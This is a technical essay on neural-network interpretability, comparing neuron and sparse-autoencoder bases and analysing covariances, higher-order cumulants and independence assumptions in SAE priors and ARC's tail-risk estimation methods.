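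In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference and because the residual stream has much more need for compression. Linsefors also points to a method that breaks a model's weights into separate components, which found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

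Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and superposition is only one possible cause. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features may instead have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. A rotation is then enough to separate them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives some evidence that other axes can be better than neurons. It found that principal components of the activations in AlexNet, an early image network, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

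### The return to neurons in 2026

Several groups have recently found that neurons in modern networks are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace which parts of a language model cause a particular output.

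In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best evidence for superposition. In one example, which Cammarata helped discover in 2019, an image network called InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature in a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

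Cammarata's main numbers for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 percent of these halves have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons in a language model as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" later came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single function.

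Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more detailed study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

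Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search.

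*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the strongest challenge to these sparsity results. It repeated the activation test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in every other family of models without mixture-of-experts layers. The number matters more than the share for a table of covariances, because the table has an entry for each pair of neurons, and going from 14,000 neurons to 286,000 raises the number of pairs from about 98 million to about 41 billion.

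The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when one includes the expert that is active on every token, which they had left untouched. The model then keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, or 12 percent under a more efficient one. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised a different concern about the choice of prompts used to study a network. Cumulants also depend on this choice, since they are averages over a particular distribution of inputs. Two neurons that are uncorrelated on ordinary text may be strongly correlated on unusual prompts.

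### Clean neurons can still be correlated

Suppose Cammarata is right and nearly every neuron has one job. It does not follow that the neurons are uncorrelated, because the things they detect may be correlated. Let one neuron detect mentions of the Titanic, on 0.1 percent of tokens, and let another detect ships, on 1 percent. Each outputs 1 or 0, and every mention of the Titanic also counts as a mention of a ship. Both neurons are perfectly clean, but their covariance is

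$$0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00099,$$

which is a correlation of 0.31. The result of Shone and Dunlap on facts suggests that this is common: if several related neurons help to recall the same fact, they will tend to be active together.

Sparse activity can also make higher-order cumulants more important. For rare events, the joint cumulant at any low order is close to the probability that all the events happen together. The fourth-order cross-cumulant with two copies of each neuron is therefore about 0.00097, almost the same as the covariance. After scaling both neurons to variance 1, the covariance is 0.31 and this cross-cumulant is 98. These cumulants do not shrink as their order rises, unlike those of a wide random network. An estimator that tracked every covariance between such neurons but assumed the higher cumulants were zero would badly misestimate how often the neurons are strongly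 active together.

A neuron with one clear effect can also have more than one cause. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. We expect this neuron to be correlated with neurons for religion and with neurons for computer security.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router creates the same kind of dependence as a shared random scale, because it switches all of an expert's neurons off together. Suppose an expert receives one token in 32, and two of its neurons are independent with mean zero on those tokens. Over all tokens, the two neurons are uncorrelated, but if each has variance 1, their fourth-order cross-cumulant is 31. The inneratom-ai experiments suggest that routing also matters for cleanness. In two such models, expert neurons looked unusually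 selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. The natural way to handle routing in a heuristic argument is to track the router's choice as its own variable.

The 2026 experiments measured how many neurons a model needs, what each neuron does and how well a description predicts its behavior. They did not measure the joint cumulants, which are needed to settle whether a short list of covariances is enough. Clean neurons could still help, because a person or an AI agent who knows what two neurons detect can often guess that they are related and add the pair to the list.

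### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks so that their neurons have simpler relations to one another. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything unnecessary for a particular simple task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons for natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. Making the weights sparser made the models less capable, though the trade-off was better in larger models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

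Sparse weights make covariances easier to propagate. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and each neuron takes input from three randomly chosen neurons in the previous layer, the covariance of two pre-activations is a sum of nine terms, compared with a million if every weight is nonzero. Fewer than 1 percent of neuron pairs in the first layer share an input, so if the inputs are independent, all the other pairs have a covariance of exactly zero. A typical rotation away from the neuron basis would lose this advantage by filling the weight matrices with nonzero entries.

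But the zeros disappear in later layers. A neuron in the second layer depends on up to nine inputs, and one in the third on up to 27. About half of all pairs share an input by the third layer, and nearly all do by the fourth. Many of these later covariances may be small, but we can no longer use the connections alone to decide which ones to leave out.

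## What does a sparse autoencoder assume about correlations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give every feature its own coordinate even when there are more features than neurons, which no rotation can do. Its training loss also assumes that the features are independent.

### The loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into $M$ non-negative coefficients, one per feature, and the decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions:

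$$e(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = D\,e(x) + b_d.$$

Column $j$ of $D$ is the direction of feature $j$, usually with length 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average, over many sampled activations, of

$$\mathcal L(x) = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{M} e_j(x).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The directions need a fixed length. Otherwise, doubling every direction's length and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

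The penalty makes some coefficients exactly zero. For a single feature whose direction has overlap $c$ with the activation, minimising $(c-e)^2 + \lambda e$ over the coefficient $e \ge 0$ gives $e = \max(c - \lambda/2,\, 0)$, so small coefficients become zero and the others shrink by $\lambda/2$. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

The penalty can also differ between sets of axes that give the same covariance matrix. Take the two sparse sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ from earlier, each active 5 percent of the time, and their 45-degree rotation $u$ and $v$. The average of $|s_1| + |s_2|$ is 0.447, and the average of $|u| + |v|$ is 0.617. An SAE with one feature for each sign of each axis would therefore have a lower loss with the source axes, which independent component analysis would also find in this example.

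### The same loss as a probabilistic model

In 2024, Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, showed that the SAE loss is a special case of the loss of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a model of how the data could have arisen. It draws hidden variables $z$ from a prior distribution $P(z)$, and then draws $x$ from a distribution $P(x|z)$, which is the decoder. The encoder $Q(z|x)$ estimates which $z$ produced a given $x$. The loss is

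$$\mathcal L_{\text{VAE}}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(z|x)\,\|\,P(z)\big) - \mathbb E_{Q(z|x)}\big[\log P(x|z)\big],$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. This loss is never less than $-\log P(x)$, so a low loss guarantees that the model gives the data a high probability.

To get the SAE loss, let the encoder put all its probability on the single point $e(x)$, and let the decoder be a Gaussian around $\hat x$ with variance $\rho$ in every direction. For the prior, draw each feature's coefficient independently from an exponential distribution with rate $\mu$:

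$$P(z) = \prod_{j=1}^{M}\mu\,e^{-\mu z_j}.$$

The two parts of the VAE loss are then

$$-\log P(e(x)) = \mu\sum_j e_j(x) - M\log\mu, \qquad -\log P(x|e(x)) = \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \frac n2\log(2\pi\rho).$$

Adding them and multiplying by $2\rho$ gives the SAE loss plus a constant, with

$$\lambda = 2\mu\rho.$$

In the lemma's wording, $\rho$ is a standard deviation and $\mu$ is a mean, but in the derivation they are a variance and a rate, so the mean coefficient is $1/\mu$. The value of $\lambda$ fixes only the product $\mu\rho$, so it doesn't determine this mean.

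The presumption of independence comes from the form of the penalty. Christiano and colleagues note that the prior factors into a product of separate distributions, one for each feature, exactly when the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. Features are independent under a prior that factors this way.

The lemma drops an infinite constant, because the KL divergence of a single point from a continuous distribution is infinite. It may be cleaner to say that the SAE looks for the most probable $z$ given $x$, the maximum a posteriori estimate. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) derive the loss this way in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. They add that the encoder only approximates this estimate, because it must produce the coefficients in one pass rather than solve a new optimisation problem for each activation.

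The exponential prior describes sparse features poorly. An exponential variable is almost never exactly zero, so a random draw from the prior would make all $M$ features active. The zeros appear only because the SAE outputs the most probable code. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) proposes a prior in which each coefficient is the sum of a random number of contributions, possibly none, so zero has a positive probability. Finding the most probable code then requires a search over all sets of active features, and the paper interprets SAEs with a fixed number of active features as an approximation to this search.

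### Other sparsity rules and other positions

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, worked out the priors for several kinds of SAE. For TopK, every set of $k$ features is equally likely to be the active set. The features are slightly dependent, because when one is active, each of the others is less likely to be. With $M$ features, the correlation between the activity of any two is $-1/(M-1)$, or about $-0.00004$ for 24,576 features. But like the small covariances in the layer of 10,000 neurons, these correlations add up. If $k = 80$ and the features were independent, the number of active features would have a variance of about 80, but the correlations reduce it to zero.

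A BatchTopK autoencoder fixes only the average number of active features per input, so the number can differ between inputs. If this number varies more than it would for independent features, a typical pair of features is positively correlated.

All these priors also treat different positions as independent. The codes for two tokens of a text, or two patches of an image, contribute separate terms to the loss, so shuffling the positions does not change it. Real activations violate this assumption. In language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 tokens can explain up to 80 percent of the variance in a token's activation. Mencattini and colleagues found that neighbouring image patches also help predict each other. When they added this dependence to the loss, their SAE recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

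Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a remainder, and assume that only the remainders are uncorrelated over time. Similarly, under the maximum-entropy default for $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, we assumed independence only between the parts of $X$ and $Z$ that $Y$ did not account for. A heuristic argument about a transformer would need something similar, because attention combines activations from different tokens. These experiments do not show whether the features within a single activation are correlated.

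### The penalty does not measure correlation

A prior is only an assumption, and the learned features may not satisfy it. The average penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_j \mathbb E[e_j(x)],$$

which depends only on the mean of each coefficient. Two features that are always active together add exactly as much to the penalty as two that are never active together, provided that their means are the same.

But the penalty can affect correlations indirectly, by changing which features the SAE learns. For example, the ship and Titanic detectors from earlier could be two perpendicular feature directions, each with coefficient 1 when its concept is present. Their coefficients would then sum to $0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011$ on average. The SAE could instead represent the Titanic by a single direction halfway between the two, with coefficient $\sqrt2$, and use the ship direction only for other ships. The reconstruction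 would still be perfect, but the average sum would fall to $0.009 + 0.0014 = 0.0104$. The correlation between the two features would also fall, from 0.31 to $-0.003$.

This shortens the list of covariances, but the ship feature no longer detects every ship. If a neuron in the next layer responds to ships in general, its input now depends on both features.

### What independence would provide

Suppose the probabilistic model is right, except that each feature can have any distribution. Then

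$$x = Bz + \zeta,$$

where the columns of $B$ are the feature directions, the entries of $z$ are independent, and $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. By the transformation law, a cumulant of $x$ is a weighted sum of the cumulants of $z$. Independence makes every cross-cumulant of $z$ zero, leaving one term per feature:

$$\kappa(x_{a_1},\dots,x_{a_k}) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\kappa_k(z_j)\,B_{a_1j}\cdots B_{a_kj} \;+\; \begin{cases}\sigma^2 & \text{if } k=2 \text{ and } a_1=a_2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

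Each feature contributes a single number, its own $k$-th cumulant, times the tensor product of $k$ copies of its direction. The noise appears only at order two because the higher cumulants of a Gaussian variable are zero. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* gives the same formula without noise.

In a larger model, 768 neurons could have 14.6 billion distinct fourth-order cumulants. If the activations came from 24,576 independent features, all these cumulants would follow from the dictionary of feature directions and 24,576 numbers, one per feature. The same directions work at every order, so each additional order would require only another 24,576 numbers. Wu and colleagues' compressed table of third-order cumulants has a similar form, but its vectors come from the network's weights rather than from learned features.

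However, the cumulants of a sparse feature are large, and they grow as the feature becomes rarer. The table gives the fourth cumulant of a feature scaled to variance 1.

| Value when active | Active 5% of the time | Active 1% | Active 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+a$ or $-a$, equally likely | 17 | 97 | 997 |
| always the same | 15 | 95 | 995 |
| exponentially distributed | 117 | 597 | 5,997 |

An exponential variable that is always active, as in the SAE's prior, has a fourth cumulant of only 6. Higher-order cumulants grow even faster as the feature becomes rarer. The sixth cumulant of the two-signed feature is 130 if the feature is active 5 percent of the time, but about 985,000 if it is active 0.1 percent of the time.

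So a few low-order cumulants may not be enough. The rare output discussed earlier, which was 10 or $-10$ on 1 percent of inputs, has the same distribution as a two-signed feature, and including its fourth and sixth cumulants made the estimate of its average after a ReLU less accurate. It is easier to keep the feature's whole distribution, which consists of just three values and their probabilities, and calculate the average directly.

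If a neuron receives equal contributions from 100 independent two-signed features, each active 5 percent of the time, its input has a fourth cumulant of $17/100 = 0.17$ after scaling to variance 1, so a Gaussian approximation works well. Independent sparse features eliminate the cross terms, but the estimator may still need a full one-dimensional distribution for each feature, especially for neurons that depend on only a few of them.

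### Learning the features without running the network

Christiano and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses these one-dimensional distributions to learn features without any sampled activations. They propose it because an SAE may never learn the features that matter on catastrophic inputs if those inputs are too rare to appear in its training data. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the method as "finding a basis for which the presumption of independence approximately applies".

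In an example from ARC, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. Multiplying their probabilities gives $10^{-40}$, but if the features were always active together, the true probability of all 20 being active would be 1 percent.

The algorithm treats the network as a chain of simple steps, each of which has a nonlinearity in only one direction:

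$$f(x) = Ax + w\,\psi(\langle Ax, u\rangle).$$

Here $A$ is a matrix, $\langle Ax,u\rangle$ is the weighted sum that enters the activation function $\psi$, and $w$ is the direction in which the step adds the result. Any MLP can be built from such steps. A layer of $n$ neurons takes $n$ steps. Each step computes one neuron's output and stores it in a new coordinate, and the last step also discards the previous layer.

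Suppose we have a model of the activations $x_1$ before a step, consisting of independent features plus Gaussian noise. We want a model of the same form for $x_2 = f(x_1)$, so that we can repeat the procedure at the next step. The algorithm adjusts the new feature directions, their distributions and the encoder to minimise the average VAE loss, which it computes from the old model.

To do this, it stores each one-dimensional distribution as a histogram. If the values lie in an interval of length $T$ and the bins have width $\varepsilon$, there are $T/\varepsilon$ bins. The encoder for each new feature may depend on $x_2$ only through $t$ weighted sums of its entries, where $t$ is small. For example, if $t = 1$, the encoder could return an exponential distribution whose parameter is one weighted sum. The algorithm finds the joint distribution of $t$ such sums as follows:

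1. It takes the corresponding $t$ weighted sums of $Ax_1$, together with $\langle Ax_1,u\rangle$. Each old feature contributes its random coefficient times a fixed vector with $t+1$ entries.
2. The coefficients are independent, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the individual contributions. The algorithm adds one feature at a time, using fast Fourier transforms on a grid with $(T/\varepsilon)^{t+1}$ cells.
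3. It convolves the result with the Gaussian noise.
4. In each cell, it applies $\psi$ to $\langle Ax_1,u\rangle$ and adds the result, with the right weights, to the other $t$ sums.

For $m_1$ old features, this takes time proportional to $m_1(T/\varepsilon)^{t+1}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Christiano and colleagues then break the VAE loss into terms that each need only a few weighted sums. The terms that take the most computation involve the encoders of two new features at once, so they need $2t$ sums and a grid with $(T/\varepsilon)^{2t+1}$ cells.

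The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of features and bins but exponential in $t$. With 100 bins, the largest grid has a million cells for $t = 1$ and 10 billion for $t = 2$. Even for $t = 1$, with 24,576 features before and after the step, evaluating the loss once by direct calculation for every pair would take on the order of $10^{19}$ operations. Training needs many evaluations, and a single MLP layer needs as many steps as it has neurons.

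Christiano and colleagues call the work an "existence proof", and it appears to have no public implementation. The later experiments in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* instead compared importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, with activation extrapolation, which estimates the rare output's probability from activations on ordinary inputs.

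Independence is also a much stronger assumption than the common view that features are directions that add up. Many distributions are not close to any sum of independent features. The method can fail even when the assumption holds. If $f$ leaves $x$ unchanged, the new model should be the same as the old one, but Christiano and colleagues report that the two differ slightly when two on–off features have directions separated by a small angle. A likely reason is that the encoder treats the features as independent given $x$. If $x$ is close to both directions, we may be able to tell that exactly one feature is active, but not which one. The features are then strongly correlated given $x$, even though they are independent before we see $x$.

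Errors can also build up from one step to the next. The loss bounds how badly each model fits the one before it, but it does not usefully bound how far the final model is from the real activations. In an example from ARC, the first layer outputs $x$ and a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$, and the second layer recomputes $h(x)$ and checks that the two values agree, so the network always returns 1. An activation model that cannot represent the relation between $x$ and $h(x)$ treats the two values as independent coin flips, which gives an estimate of 0.5.

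A low loss does not guarantee accuracy on rare events. If an event has probability $10^{-6}$ and the model assigns it $10^{-12}$, the model underestimates it by a factor of a million, but this adds only about 0.000013 to the KL divergence. ARC hoped to find a loss more sensitive to the errors that affect the probability of catastrophe.

### More features than dimensions

When $M$ is greater than $n$, the activation no longer determines the coefficients. With 768 neurons and 24,576 features, the coefficients that reproduce a given activation satisfy 768 equations in 24,576 unknowns. If we ignore non-negativity, the solutions form a space of at least 23,808 dimensions.

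With three features in two dimensions, the feature directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. Minimizing the L1 penalty gives the solution in which the smallest coefficient is zero. This solution is correct unless all three features are active, which happens on 1 in 8,000 inputs if each is independently active 5 percent of the time. Klindt and colleagues explain the general principle with compressed sensing, a theory of when sparsity is enough to recover a vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

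The directions are easier to recover in principle. A theorem cited in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* shows that the distribution of the activations determines the direction of every non-Gaussian source if the sources are independent and no two directions are parallel. For typical directions in $n$ dimensions, cumulants of orders two and four are enough when there are at most $n(n-1)/2$ sources, or 294,528 for 768 dimensions. A dictionary of 24,576 features is well below that limit, but these results don't apply unless the features are independent.

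An SAE's simple encoder can introduce correlations that are not in the data. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of the three feature directions and sets negative values to zero. It returns the right coefficients whenever one feature is active. When two are active, their directions partly cancel, so it returns 0.5 for each instead of 1. The true features are independent, but the encoder's coefficients have a correlation of about $-0.04$.

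The number of possible correlations also grows quickly with the number of features. Counting variances, 24,576 features have 302 million covariances, while 768 neurons have only 295,296. A list of feature covariances is shorter than the full neuron table only if it includes fewer than one pair in a thousand. The neuron table already gives the exact variance of every weighted sum of the activations, so the main potential advantage of an overcomplete dictionary is at order three and above, where the neuron tables become much larger.

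### Rotating and rescaling the activations

Rotating the activations does not change the SAE problem. If $x$ becomes $Qx$, we can replace $D$ with $QD$, $b_d$ with $Qb_d$ and $W_e$ with $W_eQ^\top$. The encoder then computes the same coefficients, so the penalty stays the same. The reconstruction error becomes $\lVert Qx - Q\hat x\rVert$, which equals $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert$ because rotations preserve length. Every SAE for the original activations therefore has an exact counterpart for the rotated ones. In practice, training can still give slightly different results because the Adam optimiser's updates depend on the axes.

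Rescaling the axes does change the problem. If we multiply coordinate $i$ by $s_i$, the squared error becomes

$$\sum_i s_i^2\,(x_i-\hat x_i)^2.$$

Stretching an axis by a factor of 100 makes it count 10,000 times as much in the squared reconstruction error. The probabilistic version assumes the decoder's noise has equal variance in every direction. The variance stays equal under rotation but not when axes are scaled by different amounts.

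Whitening is one way to choose the scale. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on activations from two language models, with and without whitening them first. They computed the penalty in the whitened coordinates but measured the reconstruction error in the original ones. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, whitening reduced the share of variance explained from 0.813 to 0.772. It also raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single feature from 0.757 to 0.812, and made it easier to remove one concept without affecting others. TopK SAEs showed a similar gain in classification but no significant change in the concept-removal tests. Whitening removes correlations between the input axes, but these tests did not measure correlations between the learned features.

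In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied the scaling caused by a network's readout, the final weight matrix that turns activations into a score for each possible output. The readout stretches some directions much more than others. Xiao and Wilson compared SAEs trained on the output scores with SAEs trained on the same information with this stretching removed, and measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions, where 1 is perfect.

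In their synthetic data, each activation combined a few known features, and the readout then stretched the result. When the strongest stretch was 100 times the weakest, SAEs trained on the output scores had an average recovery of 0.506. Removing the stretching raised it to 0.913. In a separate experiment with the same ratio, the features combined sparsely in the output space, and the advantage reversed. Training on the output scores gave a recovery of 0.836, compared with 0.482 after removing the stretching. The best scale therefore depends on where the sparse features originate, which is unknown in a real network.

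Weighting errors differently explains only part of the effect. In another experiment, ordinary training on the stretched data gave a recovery of 0.484. Undoing the stretch in the loss alone raised this to 0.628, and undoing it in the encoder's input as well raised it to 0.818.

Xiao and Wilson compared reconstruction in 18 combinations of model, task and sparsity, using three small language models. Removing the readout's scaling improved reconstruction of the unscaled activations in all 18, and training on the output scores improved reconstruction of those scores in 17. These differences may depend partly on how long training lasts. In a smaller test with six output labels, longer training reduced the gap in explained variance from 0.0198 to 0.0016.

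A heuristic argument might need both properties. It should give more weight to errors in directions that the readout amplifies, so that it predicts the output accurately. It also needs the scale at which the features separate best, so that the presumption of independence is reasonable. The synthetic experiments show that this scale can differ from the one that gives those errors more weight.

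## Are the correlations between learned features few and of low order?

Most learned features seem to be active together about as often as chance predicts, but it is not known whether the remaining dependence is of low order. Several groups have counted how often the features of language-model SAEs are active together. No one appears to have published measurements of third- or fourth-order cumulants between these features, or the share of pairs with a sizeable covariance.

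### How often features are active together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. They measured how often each pair of features was active on the same token and compared this with the product of the two features' frequencies, which is the rate expected if the features were independent. Many pairs occurred together less often than expected, and some more often. To find groups, they linked features that were often active on the same tokens, then removed the weakest links until no group had more than 200 members. Most features ended up on their own, and a small fraction formed groups.

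Clarke and colleagues measured co-activation, and their result depends on the threshold they used to remove weak links. They found a very large number of weak links before applying it, so a feature left with no links is not necessarily independent of the others.

In one Gemma cluster, a hub feature was active for every phrase about quantity, and other features were active for particular phrases such as "some of" and "all of". The "some of" and "all of" features were both active on phrases such as "many of", and their relative strength depended on how large the quantity was. An on–off count doesn't capture that dependence. The hub and the specific features form a hierarchy, since each specific feature implies the general one, as the Titanic detector implied the ship detector.

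Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured co-occurrence within passages rather than at single tokens. They took about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and counted two as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. One of their measures, the phi coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between two on–off variables, so it is a second-order statistic. When they divided the features into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text.

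Like the shared influence in the layer of 10,000 neurons, a shared topic can create many correlations that each look negligible. Suppose that 10 percent of tokens are code, and that 1,000 features are each active on 1 percent of code tokens, independently of one another, and never on other tokens. Any two of these features have a correlation of only 0.009, but there are 499,500 pairs, and together they make the variance of the features' sum 10 times what it would be if the features were independent across all tokens. An estimator could replace all these covariances with one variable for whether the text is code.

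*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) computed the actual covariances between the feature coefficients of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, using a million texts. Across pairs of features, the covariance had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of co-activations. Co-activation counts are therefore a fair guide to covariance, though they leave about a third of its variation unexplained.

### Pairs that exclude each other

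Covariance is a poor way to detect features that are never active together. If two features are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens but never on the same one, their correlation is

$$-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.001$ this is $-0.001$, even though the rule has no exceptions.

This may explain a result in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared five ways of measuring how closely two features are related, using nine features from SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, three each for days, colours and temperature. Neither the correlation between coefficients nor the angle between feature directions separated the three groups. The clearest results came from conditional co-activation (how often one feature is active given that the other is) and the couplings of an Ising model.

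The Ising model comes from physics. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ otherwise. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_is_i + \sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j\Big),$$

where $h_i$ accounts for how common feature $i$ is, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ for its direct relation to feature $j$. Features that exclude each other get a strongly negative coupling, however rare they are.

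This model is the maximum-entropy distribution with the given frequencies and pairwise co-activations. It therefore extends Christiano and colleagues' recommended default for a missing covariance to the case of on–off features. It uses only pairwise data, but it doesn't set the higher cumulants to zero. A heuristic argument could list couplings instead of covariances, and a short list of couplings can account for many covariances, as in a chain where only neighbours interact directly. But computing averages from the couplings can take exponential time unless the couplings form a simple structure such as a tree.

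### Dependence among three features

If we ignore how strongly features activate and record only whether they are on or off, we can compute every cumulant that involves only two features from how often each is on and how often both are. For three features, we also need to know how often all three are on at once.

Compound concepts are a likely source of such dependence. Koromilas and colleagues note that an ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for Starbucks, because adding a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature can't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. Suppose, as a simplification, that star and coffee are independent, each active on 1 percent of tokens, and that the Starbucks feature is active exactly when both are. Its correlation with each of them is 0.10, but the third-order cumulant of the three features, each scaled to variance 1, is 0.99. An estimator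 that tracked only the covariances would omit this cumulant, the strongest relation among the three features, but could include it with one extra entry.

PolySAE allows for such combinations by adding products of two and three feature coefficients to an SAE's reconstruction. Of the about 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features, 292,361 (0.6 percent) had a non-negligible learned interaction. These interactions are decoder weights, not cumulants. They were almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often the two features were active together, so a list of frequent pairs would not reveal them.

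One can test for dependence beyond covariance without computing every cumulant. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) applied the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect nonlinear relations between pairs of coordinates, to representations from several training methods. Representations from two methods that explicitly control covariances still had more of this dependence than those from the paper's own method. The same test would work on SAE features, though none of these representations came from SAEs.

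### Days on a circle

Some dependence remains whichever directions one chooses, because some concepts need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found such concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering SAE directions and examining what each cluster reconstructs. The best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, each arranged in a circle.

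Suppose a network places the seven days at equal angles on a circle, with coordinates $h_1 = \cos\theta$ and $h_2 = \sin\theta$. Both are zero when the text mentions no day. If a fraction $q$ of tokens mention a day, all seven equally often, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_1) = \mathrm{Var}(h_2) = \tfrac q2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(h_1,h_2) = 0, \qquad \mathbb E[h_1^2h_2^2] = \tfrac q8.$$

After scaling both coordinates to variance 1, their fourth-order cross-cumulant is

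$$\frac{q/8}{(q/2)^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{2q} - 1.$$

For $q = 0.001$ this is 499 under any rotation of the plane. Part of it arises because both coordinates are zero on most tokens, as with the pair that a shared switch turned on and off. Independent component analysis could not remove it either.

An SAE can avoid this large cumulant by using seven features, one per day. Each day then activates a single feature, and any two features have a correlation of about $-0.0001$ and a scaled fourth-order cross-cumulant of about $-1$. The remaining dependence is just that at most one of the seven is active at a time.

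Trained SAEs do not seem to find such a tidy solution. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the SAEs spread each curved concept over many partly redundant features, more than the number of dimensions the concept occupied. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. These features overlap, so an argument about them would have to include both positive and negative relations.

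### How correlation distorts the features

So far we have treated the learned features as given, but correlations in the data also affect which features an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five known features. They call the coordinates an SAE learns "latents" and keep "features" for the underlying concepts.

The five features had perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each was active 40 percent of the time, so on average two were active at once. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an average of two active latents per input learned all five features perfectly. A second SAE started at this correct solution but was allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from the solution. The latents for the other four features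 each took on some of the first feature but none of the other three.

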